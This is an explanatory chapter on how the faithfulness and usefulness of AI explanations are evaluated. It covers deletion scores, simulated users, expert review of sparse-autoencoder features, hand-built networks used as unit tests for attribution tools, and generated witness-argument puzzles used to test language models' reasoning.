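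## Automatic scores that need no expert

Hiding the region that a radiologist has marked shows whether a model's answer depends on it. A similar test hides the region that an explanation highlights, so it needs no radiologist. Scores based on this second test, called *deletion scores*, are especially common for text, where a program can simply delete words.

### Keep the highlighted words, then remove them

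Suppose a model judges whether film reviews are positive, and an explanation highlights some of the words in a review. A program runs the model twice more, once on the highlighted words alone and once on the rest of the review. *Sufficiency* is high if the highlighted words alone keep the model about as confident as before. *Comprehensiveness* is high if the model's confidence falls without them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define the two scores as follows:

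Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlighted words only))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. (Many other papers leave out the "1 −", so that a lower sufficiency is better.)

For example, the model might be 0.90 confident that the review "A warm and funny film with a superb cast" is positive. This probability and the others in the table are invented.

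| Highlighted words | p, highlighted words only | p, the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| warm, funny, superb | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| film, cast | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The word "superb" alone is enough for the model to make its prediction, but removing it changes little because "warm" and "funny" remain. Highlighting the whole review would give a perfect sufficiency score without showing which words mattered, so a fair comparison needs highlights of similar length. Some researchers average the scores over five lengths, from the top 1% to the top 50% of the words. This takes ten extra model runs per text and no expert time.

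### Human highlights often score poorly

Carton and colleagues applied these scores to words that people had highlighted ("rationales") in six text datasets. The tasks were to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, judge short snippets of film reviews, judge whole film reviews, answer reading-comprehension questions, check claims against Wikipedia, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. None of these tasks needs specialist knowledge. The share of words highlighted ranged from 11% in whole film reviews to 35% in snippets.

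Human highlights often didn't score well, which is surprising if they are the standard that explanations should match. Their scores also depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text, was the most accurate of the four models on nearly every dataset. Yet on five of the six datasets, the human highlights had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with much simpler models. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa and very low with the simpler models. A measure of faithfulness can reasonably differ between models, since two models can rely on different words, but this makes it a poor measure of the quality of the highlights by themselves.

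Three examples show how differently a poor score can arise:

- **An omission by the annotator.** To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, somebody highlighted part of a Wikipedia text but left out the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.005.
- **Evidence that occurs twice.** One comment contained two insults, and the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0 and comprehensiveness 0.001.
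- **A gap in what the model has learned.** One sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch, the other that he is "laying" on it. The annotator highlighted the two words that conflict, but sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues blame the model, which had not learned the expected rule.

The album and couch examples have almost the same sufficiency score. A person has to read the sentences to see that the annotator was at fault in one case and the model in the other.

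### Correcting for the answer to an empty text

The comment "makes sense. have a good one" contains no attack, so there was nothing to highlight. The empty highlight had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model also predicts "no attack" when it receives no text.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the model's confidence changes between the full text and an empty one. They call it the *null difference*:

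Null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

The sufficiency of an empty highlight is 1 minus the null difference, and the comprehensiveness of highlighting everything equals the null difference. They use these two values as baselines:

Normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty highlight) / null difference

Normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

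They then clip the results to the range 0 to 1. In the film example, suppose the model gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive. The null difference is then 0.40, so "superb" has a normalised sufficiency of (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.875 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the model instead gave an empty text 0.85, the normalised sufficiency of "superb" would be 0, because the word alone would do no better than an empty text.

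With the correction, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. In the claim-checking data, removing the highlighted evidence had mattered more for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction largely eliminated this difference, so it had probably come from the model's default answer. Similar differences between classes remained in the film reviews and reading questions.

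The corrected scores were still not very stable. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, while both scores kept changing. The scores also didn't track accuracy well. On the reading questions, the highlights had a sufficiency of 0.85, and the model answered more questions correctly when it saw only the highlighted sentences. On the film snippets, sufficiency was nearly the same, but accuracy fell.

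The two scores also don't measure whether a highlight contains unnecessary words, so Carton and colleagues removed more and more words from the highlights at random. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the words are irrelevant or repeat each other. If comprehensiveness also falls quickly, the words repeat each other, because each one returned to the rest of the text restores the prediction. The highlights for attacks, snippets and film reviews followed this pattern.

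### Texts unlike anything in the training data

The training data for a model trained on complete reviews rarely includes a review that consists only of the word "superb", or one with words removed. The model's confidence on such text may fall because evidence is missing or because the text is unlike its training data. Carton and colleagues found signs of the second effect. On four of the six datasets, a model did better on highlighted words alone if it had also been trained on such fragments.

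In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe an extreme case in which a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a program replaces the word with a placeholder that never occurred in training, so the model's output depends largely on settings such as the random numbers with which training began. Every score for this model would include that output. The researchers' remedy was to add a randomly shortened copy of each text to the training data, which reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

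Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations of film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. They also raised the score of randomly chosen words to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best genuine method had scored before any manipulation.

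A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The newer "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, described in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), blank out some of those numbers at random instead of deleting whole words. Soft sufficiency keeps more of the numbers for words that are more important according to the explanation.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this creates a new bias, because an explanation that gives high scores to everything preserves more of the text and so appears more sufficient. To correct for this, they raise each explanation's scores to a power chosen to give every explanation the same average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42, but their square roots, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, average 0.6. When they compared explanation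 methods this way on Llama and Mistral language models, no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

Other researchers adapt the model to the test. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model (trains it further) before measuring faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithfulness test as valid only if the model has been trained on the kind of altered input the test uses. Such training is practical for a developer, but a hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it. If it could, it would be testing a slightly different model from the one it bought.

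### Comparing models, and comparing scores

Some models score higher than others even when the explanation is perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four yes-or-no features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all four features are present, both models output 1, and the weights are a perfectly faithful explanation.

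Comprehensiveness is the average drop in output as we remove the features one by one, starting with the most important. For the first model the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

Real models differ more. On the same data, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models without accounting for this difference.

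They solve this by finding the lowest and highest possible scores for each text and rescaling everything between them. An exact search tries every order in which the words could be removed, which is 479 million orders for a 12-word text. An approximate search is much faster, but at its usual setting it still needs about 50,000 model runs for a 100-word text. Carton and colleagues' correction needs one extra run, on the empty text, but captures less of the difference between models.

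The two scores can also contradict each other about a single model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features whose output, after rescaling, is 1 when all are present. Two explanations each highlight two features:

| Highlighted features | Output with only these | Output without these |
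|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Features 2 and 3 score higher on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 score higher on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both scores are correct. Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on the highlighted features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it. Which one matters depends on how people will use the explanation. For instance, US lenders who refuse credit must give every principal reason, which seems closer to comprehensiveness.

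*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests the scores themselves by counting how often each one ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. This requires pairs of explanations whose faithfulness is already known, which the study produces by editing models.

Written explanations are even harder to test. These tests typically change the input and check whether the model's answer and stated reasons still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that this measures only whether the outputs are consistent, since a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes and still pass. They ran the existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test.

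### A program in place of a study participant

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who reads it. Testing whether it helps usually takes a study with human participants. These studies are expensive, so researchers tend to try only a few well-known methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening the methods beforehand with simulated users.

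A simulated user is a second machine learning model. It receives exactly what a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation, and learns from examples to answer the question the participant would be asked. If it does poorly on new examples, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information, and there is little point in showing it to people. The computer can also generate the answer key, so no expert has to supply one.

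Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- **Forward simulation:** predict the model's output for a case.
- **Counterfactual reasoning:** say whether the output would rise if a given feature increased.
- **Data bugs:** say whether the model's training data contained an error. In the version they tested on people, the faulty data gave some high earners the average age, 38, in place of their real one.

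For forward simulation, they compared the program with people in an earlier study. For the other two tasks, they recruited 80 online workers per task, 20 for each kind of information. Each worker practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more. Besides SHAP and LIME, the explanations included Anchors, which gives a rule under which the prediction stays the same, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The program's figures below come from the runs with the most data.

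| Task | Information given | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
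| | No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The program identified the most helpful explanations in all three tasks. LIME was the best choice for counterfactual reasoning but helped little in finding the data bug, so the best method seems to depend on the task.

Small differences in the program's accuracy did not show which explanation would help people more. In counterfactual reasoning, the program was most accurate with SHAP, then GAM, then no explanation. People's accuracy followed the opposite order, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The program's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well people would do. With SHAP, it found the data bug every time, while people were right about two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues warn against treating its accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, because it measures only the information in an explanation and leaves out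 human biases. The workers in the two new studies weren't specialists either, so we don't know whether a simulated user would pick the explanations that help a doctor.

### Three experts and 16,384 internal features

Language models have internal states that no person could describe one by one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks these states down into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept, such as mathematics or spelling mistakes. Researchers use language models to describe the features, and often to grade the descriptions.

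In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put people back into this process. They took 16,384 internal features of Gemma-2-9b, an openly available language model, each with descriptions by three other language models and three automatic scores per description. Three experts in interpreting language models looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then for poor descriptions, and finally for their causes. The experts gave 138, 167 and 168 labels in about two hours each. A classifier trained on each expert's labels then labelled the remaining features. The experts cost about $630 in total, at $70 an hour for a three-hour session each.

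Comparing features in pairs exposed failures that the scores for single features had missed. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover all of them except "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Each had an accurate description, so the problem appeared only when an expert compared the two.

Kim and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that flagged a feature as badly split if it was similar enough to another feature. In a reference set of 233 features, the rule caught 77% of the badly split ones, while the individual experts caught between 23% and 44%. This was partly because the rule put most features into one of two categories, "badly split" or "well explained". Of the features with no coherent pattern, it identified only 10% and labelled 58% "well explained". The experts identified 67% to 87% of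 them.

The machine-written suggestions also misled one of the experts, who read them before looking at the examples. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The other two experts usually formed their own view first and showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues recommend that such tools show the evidence before the suggestions.

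Kim and colleagues measured overall performance with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The automatic rule scored 0.36, the individual experts with their classifiers 0.37 to 0.41, and all three together 0.62. The reference set includes only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the combined score does not cover the other 16,151 features, whose labels came from the classifiers. Where the classifiers' labels could be checked, they scored between 0.23 and 0.29, though these were unusually difficult features. One of the researchers made the reference labels with help from a language model, so they are a considered opinion rather than an independent answer key.

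### Steadier than experts, on a different question

A deletion score is the same on every run if the model, explanation and settings don't change, apart from any variation due to random sampling. Experts are less consistent. In DECODE, their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and radiologists often mark different spots on the same X-ray. Deletion scores are therefore more practical for comparing several explanation methods on one model and thousands of texts, as long as the model can handle shortened texts.

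The consistency of automatic scores doesn't make them a substitute for expert marks. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 3,064 scans to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour. One version received extra training to make its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. Its maps had a hit rate of 36.0% when measured against radiologists' outlines of the tumours, compared with 27.2% for the version without this training.

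Three automatic measures of faithfulness gave mixed results for the same change. One improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. The differences are small, and they come from comparing two different networks, which Edin and colleagues warn against. Faithfulness scores also can't be expected to match agreement with the radiologists' outline on these scans, because earlier research had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A faithful heat map could therefore miss the outline.

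## Tests generated by a program from a written rule

With a real tumour, nobody can say in advance which parts of a scan a faithful heat map should highlight. Researchers avoid this problem by writing a rule and having a program use it to generate any number of cases with their correct answers. Steging and colleagues produced their welfare and tort-law cases this way to find out whether trained networks had learned a rule. The same approach can test explanation tools and language models.

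### Shapes hidden in noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), an early test of explanation tools, used a program to place T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds, and trained networks to sort the pictures into two classes. The pixels of the figures were the answer key for the explanations. In the easiest version, one class had a T at the top left and the other an L at the bottom right. In a harder version, the position and rotation of the figures varied between pictures. In another, every picture contained both figures. They were both lighter or both darker than the background in one class, and one of each in the other.

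The program made 40,000 pictures for each of twelve versions, and the researchers ran sixteen explanation methods on pictures that the networks had classified correctly. On the two harder versions just described, nearly all the methods did worse on smooth backgrounds than an edge detector, a simple image filter that does not use the network.

Part of this poor result may come from the answer key. In a smooth background, neighbouring pixels share the same noise. Suppose pixel A contains part of the figure plus noise, and pixel B next to it contains only the noise. A network that computes A − B removes the noise, and relies on B as much as on A. The key marks only A as correct, because B by itself has no relation to the class. Clark and colleagues chose this definition because a user who sees B highlighted may wrongly conclude that B is related to the outcome. But a faithful explanation of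 this network would include B and score lower for it.

A network may also use only part of a figure, which is not an error. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a score that measures the share of total importance that falls on the figure, regardless of how much of the figure that importance covers.

### Networks with weights set by hand

XAI-TRIS fixes the evidence but trains the network, so nobody knows exactly how the network uses that evidence. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty by choosing the weights themselves. Their software package pairs each of its tabular data generators with a small network built to behave in one known way. They compare these pairs to unit tests because each isolates a single kind of behaviour.

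In the simplest pair, the network computes a weighted sum, and the correct score for a feature is its weight times its value. Other pairs contain behaviour that explanation tools may find harder:

- In an *interaction*, the weight of one feature depends on another. A client's salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is older.
- In a *cancellation*, one feature removes the effect of another. A normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
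- In a *discontinuity*, the rate at which the output changes jumps at some point. A function might stay at 0 until the input reaches 100 and rise steadily after that. Just below and just above 100 the outputs are almost equal, but the slopes are 0 and 1.

For interactions and cancellations, the answer key comes from setting features to zero and recording how the output changes. Take the cancellation, and suppose that a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk by 2 points unless the patient has taken the drug. Our patient has a normal temperature and has taken the drug, so the output is 0. Write M for the network's output. The key first adds the temperature, then the drug:

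Score of the temperature = M(temperature only) − M(neither) = −2 − 0 = −2

Score of the drug = M(both) − M(temperature only) = 0 − (−2) = +2

A Shapley tool averages each feature's score over both orders of adding the features. If the temperature comes first, it gets −2 and the drug gets +2, as in the key. If the drug comes first, it has nothing to cancel and gets 0. The temperature then changes nothing, so it also gets 0. The averages are −1 for the temperature and +1 for the drug.

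Tools based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, give both the drug and the temperature a score of 0. In the built network, the drug makes the hidden units that carry the temperature output zero, and small changes to either input don't change that. *CAFE* (2023) illustrates the same failure with a network with only two inputs.

| | Temperature | Drug | Mean squared error |
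|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −2 | +2 | |
| Shapley tool | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Gradient tools | 0 | 0 | 4 |

### The order built into the answer key

For the interaction, suppose the weight of the salary is 1 for younger clients and 3 for older ones, and an older client has a salary of 2, so the output is 6. The key adds the age group first, which changes nothing while the salary is zero, and then the salary. The correct scores are 0 for the age group and 6 for the salary. The gradient tools give exactly these scores, because the slope is 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. A Shapley tool gives 2 to the age group and 4 to the salary, so it scores lower.

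The two keys thus add the features in opposite orders, with the modifying feature last in the cancellation and first in the interaction. If the cancellation key used the interaction key's order, the correct scores for the temperature and the drug would both be 0, and the gradient tools would pass. If the interaction key used the cancellation key's order, the correct scores would be 2 for the salary and 4 for the age group, and the gradient tools would fail. A Shapley tool gives scores halfway between those of the two orders, so it cannot pass with either one.

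There is a good argument for the order in the cancellation test, since a doctor would want to know that a drug was hiding the meaning of a normal temperature. But the order depends on a judgment about what makes an explanation useful, and it can't be determined from the network's weights.

### Which tools passed

Lee and colleagues ran seven common tools on 1,000 cases per test, with ten features (plus ten cancelling features in the cancellation test), and repeated everything five times. These are the average errors on the built networks, where lower is better:

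| Tool | Interaction | Cancellation | Discontinuity | Irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.90 | 62.9 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.90 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 1.90 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 2.09 | 0.000 |
| LIME, plain | 0.099 | 0.179 | 1.97 | 0.000 |
| LIME, fewer features | 0.090 | 0.092 | 2.80 | 0.000 |

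The first three tools, which use gradients or something close to them, pass the interaction test and fail the cancellation test, as in the examples worked by hand. The discontinuity test has no answer key, so its column shows how much a tool's scores change when the inputs change slightly. The scores from Shapley value sampling changed the least.

KernelSHAP estimates the same quantities as Shapley value sampling, so its much larger errors probably come from the estimation. It works from a sample of feature sets, and it came last with 20 features, which form about a million sets. In XAI-Units' *Quickstart*, a demonstration with six features and therefore 64 sets, KernelSHAP's error on cancellation was 0.045, close to the 0.031 for Shapley value sampling and well below the 0.142 for DeepLIFT.

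The most useful result is DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 in the last column. In this test, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no importance, but DeepLIFT gave them a great deal. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular library of explanation tools, which applied one of DeepLIFT's steps at the wrong stage of the calculation. Moving the step to the right stage reduced the error to zero. Asking a doctor whether an explanation looked sensible could not have revealed this bug.

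The key can also contain a mistake, as it does in a test of features whose zero value matters, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues say that a good tool should give such a feature a nonzero score. But their printed formula for the key compares the output before and after the feature is set to 0. If the feature is already 0, the output does not change, so the "correct" score is 0. Six of the seven tools had almost no error in this test on the built network, but by the printed formula, this is not evidence that they can explain a heart rate of 0.

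Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on built networks may not carry over to real ones. On a network trained on the cancellation data, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.060, about the same as Shapley value sampling, compared with 0.175 on the built network. They suspect that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so that fewer gradients vanish. The trained network also didn't follow the rule exactly, so the key was only approximately right for it.

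Because nobody can set the weights of a whole language model by hand, Lee and colleagues trained a small one to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle", so that the word must be the reason for the reply. They scored each tool by the share of importance it gave to that word. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a milder version of the model, which kept more of its general abilities, removing words still scored highest, but only 0.08.

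### Witnesses who accuse each other

Generated cases are also useful for testing language models. Researchers usually test these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Once the benchmark is public, companies may train new models on its questions, deliberately or not, and a high score may then reflect memorization. *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI* (Prakken, 2024) describes a test on US tax law that avoids this by giving each question random facts, names and numbers.

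Steging and colleagues also generated the logical structure of the questions. Their puzzles begin with a rule: "Witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying." Witness Alice says that the train is late, and witness Bob says that Alice is lying. Should it be believed that the train is late? The correct answer is no. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, the answer becomes yes. Nobody contradicts Charlie, so Bob's accusation no longer counts.

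The theory behind this, published by P. M. Dung in 1995, treats each piece of testimony as an argument. An *attack graph* shows the arguments as points, with an arrow wherever one attacks another. In a single chain, the last argument stands because nothing attacks it, the one before it falls, the one before that stands, and so on back to the first. Alice should therefore be believed if the number of witnesses is odd, and not if it is even.

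*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives a procedure that works for graphs of any shape. It starts with an empty set, E₀, and builds each new set from the last:

Eₖ₊₁ = all arguments whose every attacker is itself attacked by some argument in Eₖ

The procedure stops when the set no longer changes. Suppose Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. In the first round, only Bob and Dan are accepted, since nobody attacks them. In the second round, Charlie stays out because nobody attacks Dan. Alice also stays out because nobody has answered Bob's accusation, although Dan has answered Charlie's. The set remains {Bob, Dan}, so the answer is no.

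In this kind of branching graph, several chains of accusers lead to Alice, and she should be believed only if every chain has an even number of witnesses. The shape of the graph depends on how the other witnesses are divided into chains. With five witnesses, the four besides Alice can form chains of 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 or 1+1+1+1, which gives five graphs. There are 508 such graphs with 1 to 15 witnesses.

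The program turns a graph into text by picking from 474 names and 90 statements, such as "the mirror is broken". Even the puzzle with two witnesses has about 20 million versions. Steging and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each chain length from 1 to 25 (2,500 prompts) and five for each of the 508 graphs (2,540 prompts).

### Scores from January 2025

Steging and colleagues tested seven models in January 2025, so the results are now dated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from each company's main model at the time. The published tables swap two column headings, but readers can work out the figures for "yes" and "no" puzzles from the overall accuracy.

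| Model | Chains, all | Chains, "yes" | Chains, "no" | Branching, all | Branching, "yes" | Branching, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 92.3 | 61.1 | 86.8 | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 94.7 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 57.1 |
| Always answers "no" | 48.0 | 0 | 100 | 91.1 | 0 | 100 |

Only 45 of the 508 branching graphs have the answer "yes", so a program that always answers "no" is more accurate on them than all three models. Steging and colleagues recognise this imbalance and rely instead on the Matthews correlation, which would give such a program no credit.

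Accuracy on the chains generally fell as they got longer, and several models ended up guessing. The stronger models almost always solved the puzzle with two witnesses. But GPT-4o did poorly on even chains of four or more witnesses, while it did fairly well on odd chains of up to 25. On branching graphs with 15 witnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with two chains than with one, then improved to nearly 100% as the number of chains grew. With many chains, there is more likely to be a lone accuser whom nobody contradicts, which is enough to settle the answer.

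The seventh model, o1-preview, was an early *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved all 75 chain puzzles it received. Steging and colleagues also gave it 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and it solved 91.6% of them. In all 22 of its mistakes, it answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no". Always answering "no" would have scored higher on this selection too, at 95.4%.

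### From wrong answers to wrong reasoning

Only the final yes or no is graded in these puzzles, so any claim about how a model reasons is an inference. Prakken points out more generally that researchers could check the knowledge put into older systems, the reasoning mechanism and the output separately, but with generative models they can often check only the output.

GPT-4o answered "yes" too often, which suggests that it tended to accept whatever statement came first. Steging and colleagues shuffled the witnesses in the branching puzzles, so that Alice usually no longer came first. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 47.6% to 75.3% on "no" puzzles and fell from 94.7% to 76.4% on "yes" puzzles, as expected if the order of the statements had been influencing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.7%, but its accuracy on "yes" puzzles fell from 78.7% to 35.1%.

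The researchers also read some of the models' written answers. In the puzzle with Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan, GPT-4o considered what would follow if each witness were telling the truth or lying, then ignored Bob and concluded that Alice was truthful. This resembles reasoning about a better-known type of generated puzzle, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, 2026). Under that rule, the witness puzzle has no definite answer, because the truthful pair could be either Alice and Dan or Bob and Charlie. GPT-4o may have confused the two types, but a few written answers can't establish that, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

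Correct answers are no easier to interpret. In some answers, o1-preview pointed out that all that mattered was whether the number of witnesses was odd or even. Counting the witnesses is a valid way to solve the chains, but it doesn't show that a model can follow who discredits whom.

### Newer models and harder arguments

Steging and colleagues expected that newer models might solve their puzzles. Nobody seems to have published newer models' scores on them, but a related test covers more recent models. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) generated 1,440 problems in which arguments consist of facts and rules, and some take priority over others. In some of the twelve tasks, the model must identify which claims stand, and in others it must add something that defeats or rescues a claim.

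Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, solving 82.4% of the problems completely. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 34.5% at most. The study didn't include Claude models or OpenAI's commercial ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 88.1% of the problems in the five simplest levels and 76.5% in the five most complex. These scores can't be compared with those on the witness puzzles, where random guessing gets half the answers right. When asked to find where the support for a claim fails, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, but got only 57.5% of the answers entirely right.

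### How fresh and how clear are generated cases?

Writing another case takes almost no work, but running a model on it may be expensive or slow. Steging and colleagues gave o1-preview only a few hundred prompts because of the price. Lee and colleagues ran Shapley value sampling on 100 prompts for the language model instead of 1,000 because the method was so slow.

A model can't have memorised puzzles that didn't exist when it was trained, but it can learn the rule that produces them, especially if the rule is simple. The answer to every chain puzzle follows from whether one number is odd or even. Deveci and colleagues tested how useful such learning is by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems from their own generator. The share of new problems it solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved on kinds of problem it hadn't practised, so it had learned more than individual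 answers. But it gained 2 points or less on other researchers' tests of similar reasoning. One of those tests measures whether a model gives up a conclusion when new evidence requires it, and the model almost never did, before or after the training.

The answer key is mathematically unambiguous, but a puzzle's wording may be ambiguous. In the witness puzzles, the model must believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. Taken literally, this means the model should not believe Alice once Bob has accused her, even if Charlie then accuses Bob. The answer key relies on a further rule, missing from the prompt, that an accusation stops counting when the accuser is discredited. A literal reader would answer "no" to every puzzle with more than one witness, and would therefore be wrong whenever the number of witnesses is odd and at least three.

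This ambiguity doesn't explain most of the errors, because the models' typical mistake was to answer "yes" when the correct answer was "no" under both readings. All of o1-preview's mistakes were of this kind. But the ambiguity could explain some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on puzzles whose correct answer was "yes".

A second program can catch errors in calculating the answer key. Deveci and colleagues checked theirs with separately written software, which agreed on all 11,400 sets of arguments. Both programs implement the same theory, though, so their agreement doesn't show whether the theory describes good reasoning about evidence. In the witness puzzles, any accuser whom nobody contradicts discredits Alice. If Bob accused her, a judge would want to know whether he had been at the station and whether he had a grudge against her.

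## Doctors' step-by-step rationales and language-model judges

Unlike the witness puzzles, medicine has no one-sentence rule for what a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray mean in a particular patient, so people who know medicine have to write the answer key. For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had experts write step-by-step reasoning for 500 exam-style questions. The researchers then tested whether a language-model judge could use those steps to grade other models the way the experts would.

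Their collection, MedThink-Bench, draws on ten public sets of questions and covers ten areas, including pathology, treatment, prognosis, public health and ethics. The team dropped duplicates and questions with images, and experts picked out questions that take several steps to answer. Two physicians independently wrote the steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement, so the "consensus" behind a list is that of two or three people. Ten medical experts took part in all. They work in departments of surgery, cardiology, nursing, dentistry, data science and biostatistics, although the paper calls the people who annotated each question physicians. (The paper also uses "rationale" for the text in which a model explains its answer, whether or not that text justifies anything.)

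### Two steps out of three

One question describes a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke. He develops a fever of 38.4°C and a cough that brings up pus, and an X-ray shows a new consolidation in his right lung. His blood contains 8,900 white cells per cubic millimetre, 72% of them neutrophils. The model has to choose the most likely cause from five bacteria, and the correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The experts' reasoning has three steps:

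1. The blood count and the high temperature suggest a bacterial infection.
2. A new fever, a cough with pus and a consolidation one week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In early-onset hospital-acquired pneumonia, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause if the patient isn't on a ventilator.

Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Its explanation recognised a bacterial infection and a pneumonia of the hospital-acquired kind before it named the wrong bacterium. Zhou and colleagues give it 2 out of 3, evidently for the first two steps. The general formula is

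Score = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps for that question

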